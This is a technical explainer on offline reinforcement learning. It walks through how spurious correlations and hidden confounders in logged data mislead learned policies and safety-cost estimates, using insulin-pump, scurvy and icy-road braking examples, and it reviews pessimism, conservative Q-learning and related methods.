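# Offline reinforcement learning: spurious correlations in logged data and safety constraints as a guard

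## Learning a policy from records, and four ways the records mislead

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making policy from records of past decisions and their results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to raise the score it receives for its actions. In the offline form, it learns from a fixed set of records produced by other people or software, and tries nothing out until training is over. Researchers want this for medicine, driving and robotics, where mistakes made during training can hurt people or cost a lot of money. But records can contain patterns that stop holding once the policy starts to act. Developers often add a safety limit, such as a cap on how often a patient's blood sugar may fall too low, and then estimate from the same records whether the policy respects it. Whether that estimate protects anyone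 depends on which misleading patterns the records contain.

### The decision problem

A person with type 1 diabetes who wears an insulin pump has to decide throughout the day how fast the pump should run. The *state* is the information that bears on the decision, here the current blood glucose and pump rate, the time of day and any recent meal. The *action* is the new rate. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens next, say 1 point for every ten minutes that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the usual target range, and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The wearer's habits and a program that controls the pump are both policies.

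A *Markov decision process* combines these parts with two more: the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each next state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This assumption is false if yesterday's long run still lowers today's glucose and the state leaves out exercise.

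The *value function* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a recursion:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state and $a'$ the action that $\pi$ takes there. Many offline methods learn $Q$ by fitting this equation to records. Because the equation is recursive, the estimate for a common state depends on the estimates for the states that may follow it, so an error about a rarely recorded state spreads to the common states that can lead to it.

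A safety limit calls for a second score. A *constrained decision process* is a decision process with a cost besides the reward and a limit on that cost. With $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$, and $d$ for the limit, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

For the pump, the cost could be 1 for every ten minutes below 70 mg/dL. The limit applies to an average, so if $d$ is 3 a day (half an hour) and we ignore discounting, a policy satisfies the constraint even if nine wearers in ten never go low and the tenth spends five hours a day below 70. Both averages also have the subscript $\pi$ because they describe what happens when the new policy acts, but the records show what happened when somebody else was acting.

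### Records in place of trials

The *logged data* is the fixed set of recorded states, actions, rewards and costs, and the *behaviour policy* is the people or system whose decisions produced it. In a hospital, the behaviour policy is a blend of many clinicians' judgement that nobody has written down as a rule.

Medicine has the clearest reason to learn from records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) points out that a program exploring potentially harmful treatments would expose patients to risks that only a formal trial could justify. The standard tutorial, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), adds that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat patients, and that using a partly trained one is out of the question. In other fields, the obstacle is the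 amount of real-world interaction required. A sales chatbot that learns by trial needs a great many conversations with live customers, and a cooking robot would have to practise each dish in many different kitchens.

The errors show up during *deployment*, when the learned policy chooses the actions itself. A policy that only copied the behaviour policy would mostly stay in situations that the records contain, but *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that copying often cannot beat the people copied. To do better, the policy has to act differently, and it then depends on estimates of what would happen after actions that the records may hardly contain.

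*Coverage* is how often the logged data contain the states and actions that a policy would visit. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives one way to make this exact. It defines the support of a state as the actions that each make up more than some small share of those recorded there. A state that never occurs in the records has empty support, and a learned policy can easily reach such a state. For example, one unusual dose leads to an unusual glucose level, where the value estimates rest on almost no data, so the next dose may be worse. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program would see the bad result and revise its estimate, but offline it gets no new results to learn from.

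Levine and colleagues show how fast such errors can accumulate, using a theorem that Ross and colleagues published in 2011. If a policy is trained on records that mark the best action in every state, and it errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like the recorded ones, the expected number of mistakes over $H$ decisions can grow as $H^2\epsilon$. The growth would be only $H\epsilon$ if the policy could gather new states by acting and someone marked the best action in those too. The square arises because a mistake at any of the $H$ steps may lead the policy into unfamiliar states, where it may keep erring for all the remaining steps. A policy that adjusts a pump every ten minutes for 48 hours makes 288 decisions. With $\epsilon$ at one in a thousand, the linear formula gives about 0.3 mistakes and the squared one about 83. The squared figure is a worst case, but the theorem also assumes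 that the best action is known for every recorded state, and offline learners don't have that information.

An experiment by Frost and colleagues is consistent with this. They used a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept in place of animal studies, and trained policies on two forms of the same simulated records. One form kept each decision whole, however long it lasted. The other split every decision into ten-minute pieces, so a two-hour infusion became twelve separate choices. Policies trained on the split records scored lower, even in a version of the simulator that let them decide every ten minutes. The researchers suspect that more decisions meant more chances to drift into unfamiliar states.

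*Off-policy evaluation* uses logged data to estimate how a policy that did not produce the data would perform. Developers use it in place of a trial they cannot run, to estimate both the reward and the cost in a constrained decision process.

### Seeing an action and choosing it

Any such estimate has to use observed outcomes to predict the effects of an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $P(Y \mid X = x)$ for the probability of an outcome $Y$ among cases where $X$ happened to be $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ for the probability of $Y$ if someone set $X$ to $x$ for everybody. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with sailors and scurvy. The first expression gives the probability of scurvy among sailors who ate fruit, while the second gives the probability if every sailor had to eat it.

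Suppose a ship carries 200 sailors, 100 of them sickly and 100 robust. Fruit cuts a sickly sailor's risk of scurvy from 80% to 50%, and a robust sailor's from 20% to 10%. The ship's surgeon can tell the two groups apart and gives fruit to 80 of the sickly and 20 of the robust, but the log records only who ate fruit and who fell ill. Of the 100 sailors who eat fruit, 42 fall ill (40 sickly, 2 robust). Of the 100 who don't, 32 fall ill (16 sickly, 16 robust). A reader of the log would conclude that fruit causes scurvy. But giving fruit to everyone would lead to 60 cases, compared with 100 if no one got it.

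A deployed policy corresponds to the "do" probability because it sets the action itself, so the surgeon's reasons for choosing no longer affect it. Unless somebody randomised the actions, logged data show only what happened while those reasons did affect the choice. The two probabilities agree when the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that an unrecorded quantity does not make the probabilities differ if it affects the outcome but never influenced the logged action.

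### Four kinds of spurious correlation

A *spurious correlation* is an association in the logged data that does not hold when the learned policy acts. Four kinds recur in offline learning, and they call for different responses. A useful test is whether the error would vanish with unlimited records from the same decision-makers in the same setting, with the same columns and data preparation.

| Kind | What passes for a real effect | Would the error vanish with unlimited records of the same sort? |
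|---|---|---|
| Chance results in thinly covered actions | A lucky run in a handful of records | Yes, for actions that the behaviour policy sometimes takes |
| Hidden confounders | The influence of something unrecorded that also swayed the choice of action | No |
| Features that merely accompany success | A recorded feature that was present when things went well | No, if the feature and the real cause always occur together |
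| Distortions made when records are prepared | An average or an order of events that the preparation created | No |

Small samples produce chance results, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate makes the problem worse. Suppose an action works half the time and appears three times in the log for some state. It has a one in eight chance of succeeding all three times. Among twenty such actions, there is about a 93% chance that at least one does so, and the learner then picks one of those. With three million records of each action, every estimate would be close to one half, but even a log that large has no records of actions the behaviour policy never takes. The dominant response to chance results is *pessimism*, which lowers the estimated value of actions in proportion to how uncertain the estimate is.

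A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded factor that influenced both the logged action and its outcome, like sickliness on the ship. In a medical example from Da Costa Cunha and colleagues, experienced doctors may prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient's condition is severe, and severe cases tend to go badly whatever the treatment. The records then show aggressive treatment alongside poor outcomes even if it helps. Collecting more records doesn't fix this. With a million times as many people on the ship, the fruit-eaters' scurvy rate would still be 42%, and the comparison would still point the wrong way, only with a smaller margin of error. Confounding can also make an action look safer than it is. If nurses raise insulin quickly only for patients whom they have just watched eat, and the log omits meals, then quick increases look safe, and a cost estimate from that log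 understates the danger of using them on everybody. A decision process whose logged actions depended on a hidden confounder is a *confounded decision process*. Papers shorten this name and the unrelated "constrained decision process" to the same four letters.

A policy may rely on a recorded feature that merely accompanies success, an error called *causal confusion*. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues imagine a car that learns to drive in sunny California, where a blue sky goes with safe acceleration, and then fails under Seattle's clouds. More sunny drives would not help. A few grey days with good driving might, because an unlimited log would then contain enough of them to separate the sky from the state of the road, at least in principle. Whether more data helps therefore depends on how closely the feature and the real cause go together.

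The fourth kind arises later, when someone turns the raw records into a table. Clinical measurements come at irregular times, but most learning methods need regular steps, so researchers average the records over fixed intervals, or bins. The recommended procedure pairs each bin's action with the average observation from the bin before, which can reverse cause and effect. For example, a patient's glucose might jump at 1 p.m. and a nurse might raise the insulin infusion at 1:14. (Fourteen minutes was the median delay that Frost and colleagues found for high readings in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients.) With four-hour bins, the nurse's decision appears to follow a morning of steady glucose and to cause the jump. In the hospital records, this reversal affected more than 70% of the pairs of a glucose reading and the adjustment it prompted. In the simulator, policies trained on four-hour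 bins scored up to 60% worse than policies trained on unaltered records, and worse than the behaviour policy.

Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, had already produced a reversal of this sort in a simulation. They generated a series of measurements in which low recent readings made an action more likely, averaged the readings into bins, and estimated the action's effect. With bins 20 and 25 time steps wide, the estimate had the wrong sign. When the actions did not depend on the readings, the estimates were accurate at every bin width. Schulam and Saria therefore call the error a form of confounding, because averaging discards recorded details that influenced the action.

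*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves when more data cannot make up for such a loss. It studies single decisions and a release that merges detailed histories into coarser records, as when Yahoo published logs that described each user by six numbers instead of 1,193 features. The released records are guaranteed to determine the new policy's value only if, for each action, the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking it to the behaviour policy's is the same for all histories merged into one record. Otherwise, two environments in which the new policy has different values can produce identical records, and a longer log cannot distinguish them, even if the analyst knows both policies exactly. The same release can therefore be enough to evaluate one policy but not another. Four-hour glucose averages may be enough for a policy that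 responds only to the average. They are not guaranteed to be enough for a policy that doses differently when glucose is rising than when it is falling, unless the clinicians' own choices varied in the same proportion.

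## Chance results and pessimism

Suppose a log covers twenty-one actions in a single state. One action earns 0.5 on average and has 10,000 records. The other twenty earn nothing on average and have one record each. Every recorded reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so an average over $N$ records typically differs from the true mean by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.01 for the first action and 1 for each of the others.

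A learner that picks the highest average will almost always pick a worthless action. The good action's average is close to 0.5, but the highest of the twenty single records is about 1.87 on average, and all twenty are below 0.5 in only about one log in 1,600. Each of the twenty-one averages is unbiased, as likely to be too high as too low, so the error comes from taking the maximum.

The simplest form of pessimism is to subtract $3/\sqrt{N}$ from each average before comparing them. This lowers the good action's average by 0.03, to about 0.47, and lowers each of the others by 3. A worthless action then beats the good one only if its single record exceeds about 3.47. The chance of that is about 0.026% for any one worthless action and about 0.5% for at least one of the twenty.

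### Three sources of loss

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyze a sequence of $H$ decisions, each earning a reward between 0 and 1, with no discounting. The learner uses the log to estimate a value $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$ at each step $h$, and derives a policy $\hat\pi$ from these estimates. The loss is the expected total reward of the best possible policy, $\pi^*$, minus that of $\hat\pi$.

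The error at each step is the gap between a correct one-step calculation and the learner's estimate:

$$\iota_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_h + \hat V_{h+1}(s') \mid s,a\right] - \hat Q_h(s,a)$$

Here $\hat V_{h+1}(s')$ is the value that the learner has assigned to the next state. If $\iota_h$ is negative, the estimate is too high. Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is always the sum of three terms:

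$$\underbrace{-\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\iota_h\right]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\iota_h\right]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\right]}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

The spurious-correlation term adds up the overestimates along the learned policy's path. The intrinsic-uncertainty term adds up the underestimates along the best policy's path. The optimisation term compares the two policies' actions using the learner's estimates, so it is zero or negative whenever the learner picks the action with the highest estimate.

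In the twenty-one-action example, the learner picks an action with an estimated value of 1.87 and a true value of zero, so the spurious-correlation term is about 1.87. The intrinsic uncertainty is close to zero because 10,000 records give an accurate estimate of the good action's value. The optimisation term is about 0.5 − 1.87 = −1.37. The three terms sum to 0.5, which is what the learner loses by missing the good action.

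The spurious-correlation term can be this large even when the estimates are unbiased, because the policy and the errors come from the same data. If the policy had been chosen without looking at the log, its actions would be overestimated and underestimated equally often, and the term would average zero. But the learner chose its action because the estimate was high, and the estimate was high mainly because of its error. A new record of that action would be worth 0 on average. Jin and colleagues use "spurious correlation" only for this link between policy and error, so their usage covers chance results but not the other kinds of spurious correlation.

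### Pessimistic value iteration

Their remedy, pessimistic value iteration, makes the subtraction at every decision. It works backwards from the last decision to the first:

1. For each state and action, estimate from the records the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. After the last decision, that value is zero.
2. Compute a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, which is larger where the records are fewer, and subtract it.
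3. Cut the result to the range from 0 to $H-h+1$, the most that the remaining decisions could earn.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result.
5. Give the state the value of that action, and move back one decision.

Step 1 of the next round uses the value from step 5, so a penalty carries over to earlier decisions. An insulin dose that appears thousands of times in the log still gets a low value if it tends to lead to a glucose level that the log hardly contains.

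Ordinary reinforcement learning often adds the uncertainty term instead of subtracting it. This bonus makes a program try uncertain actions and so collect data about them, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Offline, it would only steer the program towards actions with little support in the logged data.

The guarantee requires a penalty that is large enough. With probability at least $1-\xi$, the estimate in step 1 must lie within $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ of the correct value, for every state, action and step at once. If so, then

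$$\text{loss} \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

With a single decision, the proof is short. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action and $a^*$ the best one. The true value of $\hat a$ is at least its penalised estimate, since the penalty covers the error. That penalised estimate is at least as high as the one for $a^*$, since the learner preferred $\hat a$. The penalised estimate for $a^*$ is at most $2\Gamma(a^*)$ below its true value, because the error and the penalty each lower it by at most $\Gamma(a^*)$. In the twenty-one-action example, this limits the loss to 0.06. Any mistake would lose 0.5, so the learner makes none when all twenty-one estimates lie within their penalties, which happens in about 94% of logs. The true success rate is about 99.5%, because most estimates that fall outside their penalties don't cause a mistake.

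The bound depends only on the penalties along the best policy's path, so it gets no worse if bad actions have one record or none. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the log covered every state and action reasonably well, which real logs rarely do. The bound also implies that the learned policy can beat the behaviour policy, even if the log contains mostly poor actions, as long as the best ones appear often enough.

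Jin and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, there is some problem and some log on which the expected loss is at least a constant multiple of the same sum of uncertainties along the best path, without the scaling factor in their own penalty. They conclude that pessimism is close to the best possible approach. But the scaling factor grows with the number of decisions and the number of features that describe a state and action, so in a long problem the upper bound can be far above the lower one. If the log covers the best path well, the upper bound shrinks in proportion to $H^2/\sqrt{K}$ for a log of $K$ recorded sequences of $H$ decisions. Ignoring constants and features, a log of two-day pump runs with 288 decisions each would need about 83,000 sequences before this bound fell below the worst possible loss. The theorem is therefore more useful for designing a method than for certifying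 a particular controller.

### What the guarantee assumes about the log

The theorem also assumes what Jin and colleagues call *compliance*. A log is compliant with a decision process if the probability of each reward and next state, given everything recorded so far, equals the probability the process assigns to them given only the current state and action. This means that the earlier history must not improve predictions made from the current state and action, and that the logged outcomes must follow the same probabilities as the process in which the policy will act.

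Jin and colleagues describe the compliance assumption as minimal. The experimenter may choose actions in any way, even adversarially, and may keep improving the behaviour policy while the log grows, with no requirement to explore. But the choice of actions must not depend on unrecorded information that also affects the outcome, so a hidden confounder like sickliness on the scurvy ship violates the assumption.

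A log is also non-compliant when the recorded state leaves out the previous day's exercise, because earlier readings then help to predict the next one. Data preparation can also make a compliant log non-compliant. The four-hour bins used by Frost and colleagues reversed cause and effect, so the table contained transitions that will not occur in deployment under any policy.

An analyst can partly check whether a log is compliant. If earlier readings help predict the next state even when the current state and action are known, the log is not compliant. But the analyst can't tell from the log whether its transitions match those that the new policy would cause.

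Pessimism does not protect against such a breach, because the penalty measures how much the estimates would vary between logs of the same sort. With the four-hour bins, adding more patients reduces that variation but leaves the reversal of cause and effect in place. The penalty therefore shrinks towards zero while the estimate stays wrong.

### Penalties for large problems

Counting records works when states and actions form a short list. In the general case, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a model of the transitions from the records and penalises the values of poorly covered pairs. But a robot, or a pump controller that takes in exact glucose, time and recent doses, will hardly ever meet the same state twice. Such systems estimate $Q$ with a neural network, called a *critic*, which produces a value for any input, recorded or not. *A Survey of Reinforcement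 Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the network can assign high values to inputs unlike any in the log, which has no data to correct them. The maximum in the recursion then picks out those values and passes them back to earlier states.

*Conservative Q-learning*, which Aviral Kumar and three colleagues published in 2020, changes what the critic learns. Besides fitting the records, the critic has to keep its values low for the actions that the learned policy prefers, compared with the actions in the log. With $y$ for the usual target (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state), the critic minimises

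$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right] + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{log}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If every state and action had its own entry in a table, setting the derivative to zero would give

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

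with $\pi_\beta$ for the behaviour policy. If the learned policy takes a dose half the time and clinicians took it 5% of the time, the ratio is 10 and the value drops by $9\alpha$. A dose that clinicians chose more often than the learned policy does gains a little. The ratio is the same whether the log holds two hundred records of that state or two million, while a penalty of the form $3/\sqrt{N}$ would shrink a hundredfold. Conservative Q-learning thus penalises departure from past practice, which is related to uncertainty but differs from it.

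Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to stay closer to the theory. Their method, SCORE, trains five critics on the same log from different random starting points. The critics tend to agree where the log has plenty of similar records and to differ elsewhere. SCORE measures uncertainty by the standard deviation $u(s,a)$ of their five estimates and subtracts $\beta\,u(s,a)$ from each critic's target.

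Early in training, disagreement among the critics is not a useful measure of uncertainty, and a policy can drift to actions whose value estimates are meaningless. SCORE therefore adds a second penalty, for departing from the recorded actions, and gradually reduces its weight during training so that the uncertainty penalty takes over. When Deng and colleagues removed this second penalty in tests on data from a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the measured uncertainty rose sharply and then swung between enormous values.

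SCORE was tested on D4RL, a standard set of logs from simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Over fifteen logs from three walking and hopping robots, SCORE averaged 77.0, conservative Q-learning 70.5, and PBRL, an earlier method based on disagreement between critics, 76.6. The difference between SCORE and PBRL is well within the variation between training runs. SCORE's gain in speed was clearer, with one round of training taking 16 to 18 seconds, compared with 32 to 35 for conservative Q-learning and 52 to 55 for PBRL. Without the uncertainty penalty, the value estimates rose and one of the robots did far worse. With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 2.0, about four to twenty times the settings that worked, the estimates fell to large negative numbers and the policy learned little.

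Deng and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of SCORE converges towards the best policy, up to the intrinsic uncertainty. The proof assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error. Using five networks and a hand-tuned $\beta$ does not ensure this, so the guarantee does not apply to the program that produced the scores.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A benchmark score may have little to do with how well a method uses rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard logs with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 policies using five offline algorithms. On the hopping robot, whose task is to move forward fast without falling, policies trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the behaviour policy, and some beat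 policies trained on the true rewards. The policies trained on wrong rewards also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the false rewards favoured staying upright.

Li and colleagues explain this by pessimism combined with the way people collect data. For example, the recording of a hopping robot stops when it falls. A pessimistic learner gives a low value to anything beyond the recorded states, and the backward calculation passes that low value to the actions that lead there. So the learner avoids falling because the log ends there, whatever the rewards are. Li and colleagues call this the *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves an implicit constrained decision process, in which every state-action pair outside the log has a cost of 1 and the limit is zero.

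Staying inside the log is a good strategy only if the log favours good behaviour. In many logs of the hopping robot, the longest recordings are also the best. The simulated cheetah has no such pattern, because all its recordings last 1,000 steps, and its policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Staying inside the log also helped less when the log contained a wide mixture of behaviour, because there were many ways to stay inside it, some of them poor. Broader coverage can therefore make a method more sensitive to mistakes in the reward.

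The finding suggests a simple way to get a safe policy. If the log contains only safe states, and some safe policy always stays within those states, then a sufficiently pessimistic learner will rarely reach an unsafe state. Li and colleagues tried this on Safety Gymnasium, which provides simulated tasks with safety costs. They deleted every transition with a cost and ran two ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The algorithms performed comparably to the best specialised safety method for each task, and costs were generally low, except in tasks where the robot has to move in a circle. They call these results preliminary.

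Li and colleagues also warn that the bias in a log can work against what the user wants. This could plausibly happen in intensive care, where patients who recover leave, so the longest records may belong to the sickest. If the dataset treats discharge as the end of the data rather than as a success, a pessimistic learner would favour treatment that keeps patients in the unit. They recommend evaluating a method by also training it on false rewards. If the score barely drops, most of it came from the log rather than the rewards.

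### Whether pessimism should remain the default

Pessimism makes a learner more likely to miss the best action when that action has few records. Suppose one action is worth 0 and has 10,000 records, while another is worth 0.5 and has one record. A learner that compares plain averages picks the better action about 69% of the time. Subtracting $3/\sqrt{N}$ from each average reduces this to about 0.7%. This is consistent with the theorem, which here bounds the loss by 6, although the learner can lose at most 0.5.

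Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether pessimism (which they call conservatism) deserves its place as the general principle. They describe the choice as one between two objectives. Let $J(\pi,m)$ be the total reward of policy $\pi$ if the world works like model $m$, and consider all the models that fit the log. A conservative method looks for the policy with the best worst case, while a Bayesian method weights the models by their probability given the log and looks for the best average:

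$$\max_\pi \min_m J(\pi,m) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_m\left[J(\pi,m)\right]$$

A game of 100 rounds with two options illustrates the difference between a pessimistic learner and a Bayesian one. One option gives a reward half the time and is the only one in the log. With a large enough penalty, the pessimistic learner picks this familiar option in every round. The Bayesian learner takes into account what has happened so far in the game, so it tries the unknown option a few times and then settles on whichever looks better. It loses a little during the trial if the unknown option is worse, but gains for most of the game if that option is better.

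NEUBAY, a program for larger problems, trains 100 models of the environment on the log and trains the policy in simulations run with them. Without a penalty for uncertainty, overestimated values should be a serious problem, and NEUBAY limits them by simulating far ahead. After $k$ simulated steps, the critic's estimate for the final state has a weight of only $\gamma^k$, which is under 8% when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $k$ is 256. The simulation stops when the models' predictions differ more than they ever do on recorded data. NEUBAY therefore still relies on a measure of uncertainty, but uses it to decide when to end a simulation, without lowering any reward. When NEUBAY stopped simulations much earlier, value estimates grew very large and scores fell to almost nothing on many logs.

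The results favour neither side overall. On twelve D4RL logs of walking and hopping robots, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method and 61.6 for conservative Q-learning. On six logs of a robot navigating a maze, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best conservative method that also learns a model of the environment. NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of eleven logs of poor behaviour, five of seven logs of middling behaviour with moderate coverage, and only three of fifteen logs of middling behaviour with narrow coverage. Adding a penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one hopping log with narrow coverage, but even a small penalty cut its average from 43.2 to 5.0 on the four maze logs where it had scored above zero.

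These scores also depend on information that an offline user would not have. The researchers chose the settings for each log by running the finished policies in the true environment, which is common practice in the field and was also done for the methods they compared against. Somebody with only a hospital's records would have to find the right strength of penalty without running those tests.

Other researchers keep pessimism but try to apply it more selectively. *UNIQ* (2026) adapts the strength of the pessimism with a statistical calibration technique, and *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) argues that pessimism's structure matters more than its amount.

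In their 2026 position paper, Ni and colleagues limit their case against pessimism to policies that will keep learning after deployment. They argue that offline training should prepare these policies to learn. A conservative method gives unrecorded actions almost no probability, so later training may never try them, even if they are good. Ni and colleagues accept that caution fits high-stakes uses and that some conservatism may still be necessary. They also accept that later training can handle adaptation by itself when online experience is plentiful, but argue that a narrow starting policy recovers slowly when experience is scarce.

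In the two-option game, a bad trial loses one round's payoff, but an adaptive insulin pump that tests an unrecorded dose tests it on the wearer. The Bayesian objective that Ni and colleagues maximise contains no limit on harm. Designers who want caution about harm also have to add the penalty to the estimated harm, instead of subtracting it as they would for reward, because an action with few records can look safe by chance as easily as it can look good.

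## Hidden causes of logged actions

A dangerous action can look safe by chance when the log has few records of it, or because of a hidden confounder even when the log has millions.

### Braking on roads that may be icy

Suppose a company trains a braking policy on the records of human drivers. Each record shows whether the driver braked lightly or hard and whether the car crashed. Half of the roads are icy. The drivers can see the ice, but the log has no column for it. On a dry road, the risk of a crash is 2% with light braking and 1% with hard braking. On an icy road, it is 40% with light braking and 20% with hard. Hard braking therefore halves the risk everywhere. Drivers brake hard on 10% of dry roads and 90% of icy ones, so 10,000 records would typically look like this:

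| Road (not in the log) | Braking | Records | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Light | 4,500 | 90 |
| Dry | Hard | 500 | 5 |
| Icy | Light | 500 | 200 |
| Icy | Hard | 4,500 | 900 |

The company sees only the totals for each kind of braking. There were 290 crashes in 5,000 records of light braking (5.8%) and 905 in 5,000 records of hard braking (18.1%), so light braking looks about three times safer.

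A deployed policy that always brakes lightly, on both icy and dry roads, has a crash rate of 21%, the plain average of 2% and 40%. A policy that always brakes hard has a crash rate of 10.5%. The drivers' own rate was 1,195 in 10,000, or about 12%. From the log, the company would expect light braking to halve the number of crashes, but it would get 75% more. Always braking hard looks worse in the log but would have led to slightly fewer crashes than the drivers had.

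### Where the mismatch comes from

In a confounded decision process, every step has a hidden condition $u$ as well as a recorded state $s$. The condition occurs with probability $P(u \mid s)$. It affects both the logged action, which the behaviour policy picks with probability $\pi_\beta(a \mid s,u)$, and the next state, which has probability $P(s' \mid s,a,u)$. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2020) gives an early formal definition, in which the condition can also affect the reward. The learned policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ can depend only on the recorded state.

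When the deployed policy takes an action, it does so without regard to $u$, so each hidden condition counts as often as it occurs:

$$P(s' \mid s, do(a)) = \sum_u P(u \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,u)$$

An estimate from the log uses only the cases in which the logger took action $a$, and the hidden conditions may have a different mix there. By Bayes' rule, condition $u$ makes up a share $P(u \mid s)\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s,u)/\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ of those cases, where $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ is the overall frequency of the action in state $s$. As Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, show, the log therefore contains one extra factor:

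$$P_{\text{log}}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_u P(u \mid s)\,\frac{\pi_\beta(a \mid s,u)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}\,P(s' \mid s,a,u)$$

The factor is above 1 for conditions that made the action more likely than usual and below 1 for conditions that made it less likely. Drivers brake hard 90% of the time on ice and 50% of the time overall, so icy roads get a factor of 1.8 in the hard-braking records and dry roads get 0.2. The recorded crash rate for hard braking is $0.5 \times 1.8 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 1\% = 18.1\%$. In the light-braking records the factors swap, which gives $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 1.8 \times 2\% = 5.8\%$.

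The recursion for $Q$ needs the "do" probabilities, but a learner that fits it to the log uses the recorded ones.

### Why more records and pessimism don't help

With more records, the two estimates converge on 5.8% and 18.1%, and nothing in the log shows that these figures are wrong. In a region without ice, where hard braking makes cars skid, the true risks could be 5.8% for light braking and 18.1% for hard. If drivers there chose between the two at random, their log would have the same statistics as the first one, but the best policy would be the opposite. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) makes this point with a similar pair of "worlds". An analyst needs information from outside the log to know which one is real.

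A pessimistic learner would add a penalty to each estimated crash rate. With 5,000 records of each action, the earlier formula, $3/\sqrt{N}$, gives a penalty of 4.2 percentage points. This raises the estimated crash rate to 10.0% for light braking, still less than half its true risk, and to 22.3% for hard braking. With five million records of each, the penalty is only about 0.13 points. Both actions have the same number of records and so get the same penalty, which means light braking looks safer at any log size.

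Conservative Q-learning penalises departures from past practice, which doesn't help here either. Drivers braked lightly half the time and hard half the time, so always braking lightly and always braking hard depart equally far from what they did. A very strong penalty would make the policy copy the recorded frequencies and brake hard on a random half of occasions. Its crash rate would be about 16%, against the drivers' 12%, because it would brake hard as often as they did but not on the same roads. An evaluation from the log would estimate the policy's crash rate at 12%.

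Pace and colleagues split the uncertainty about a value into three parts. The first comes from random outcomes, the second from too few records, and the third, which they call "delphic" uncertainty, from the range of hidden conditions that could explain the same log. They show that delphic uncertainty remains even with unlimited records and no randomness. A learner can penalise it too, but only after somebody has decided which hidden conditions to consider.

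### When to expect confounding

The extra factor equals 1 if the logger's choices did not depend on the hidden condition, for example because a program chose the actions using only logged inputs, or because someone randomised them. If a coin flip had decided how hard each driver braked, each row of the table would have about 2,500 records. Light braking would then have about 1,050 crashes in 5,000 records, which is the correct 21%, even though nobody recorded the ice.

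The D4RL logs of walking and hopping robots come from policies that saw the same state the log contains, so a good score on these logs is not evidence that a method can handle hidden confounders.

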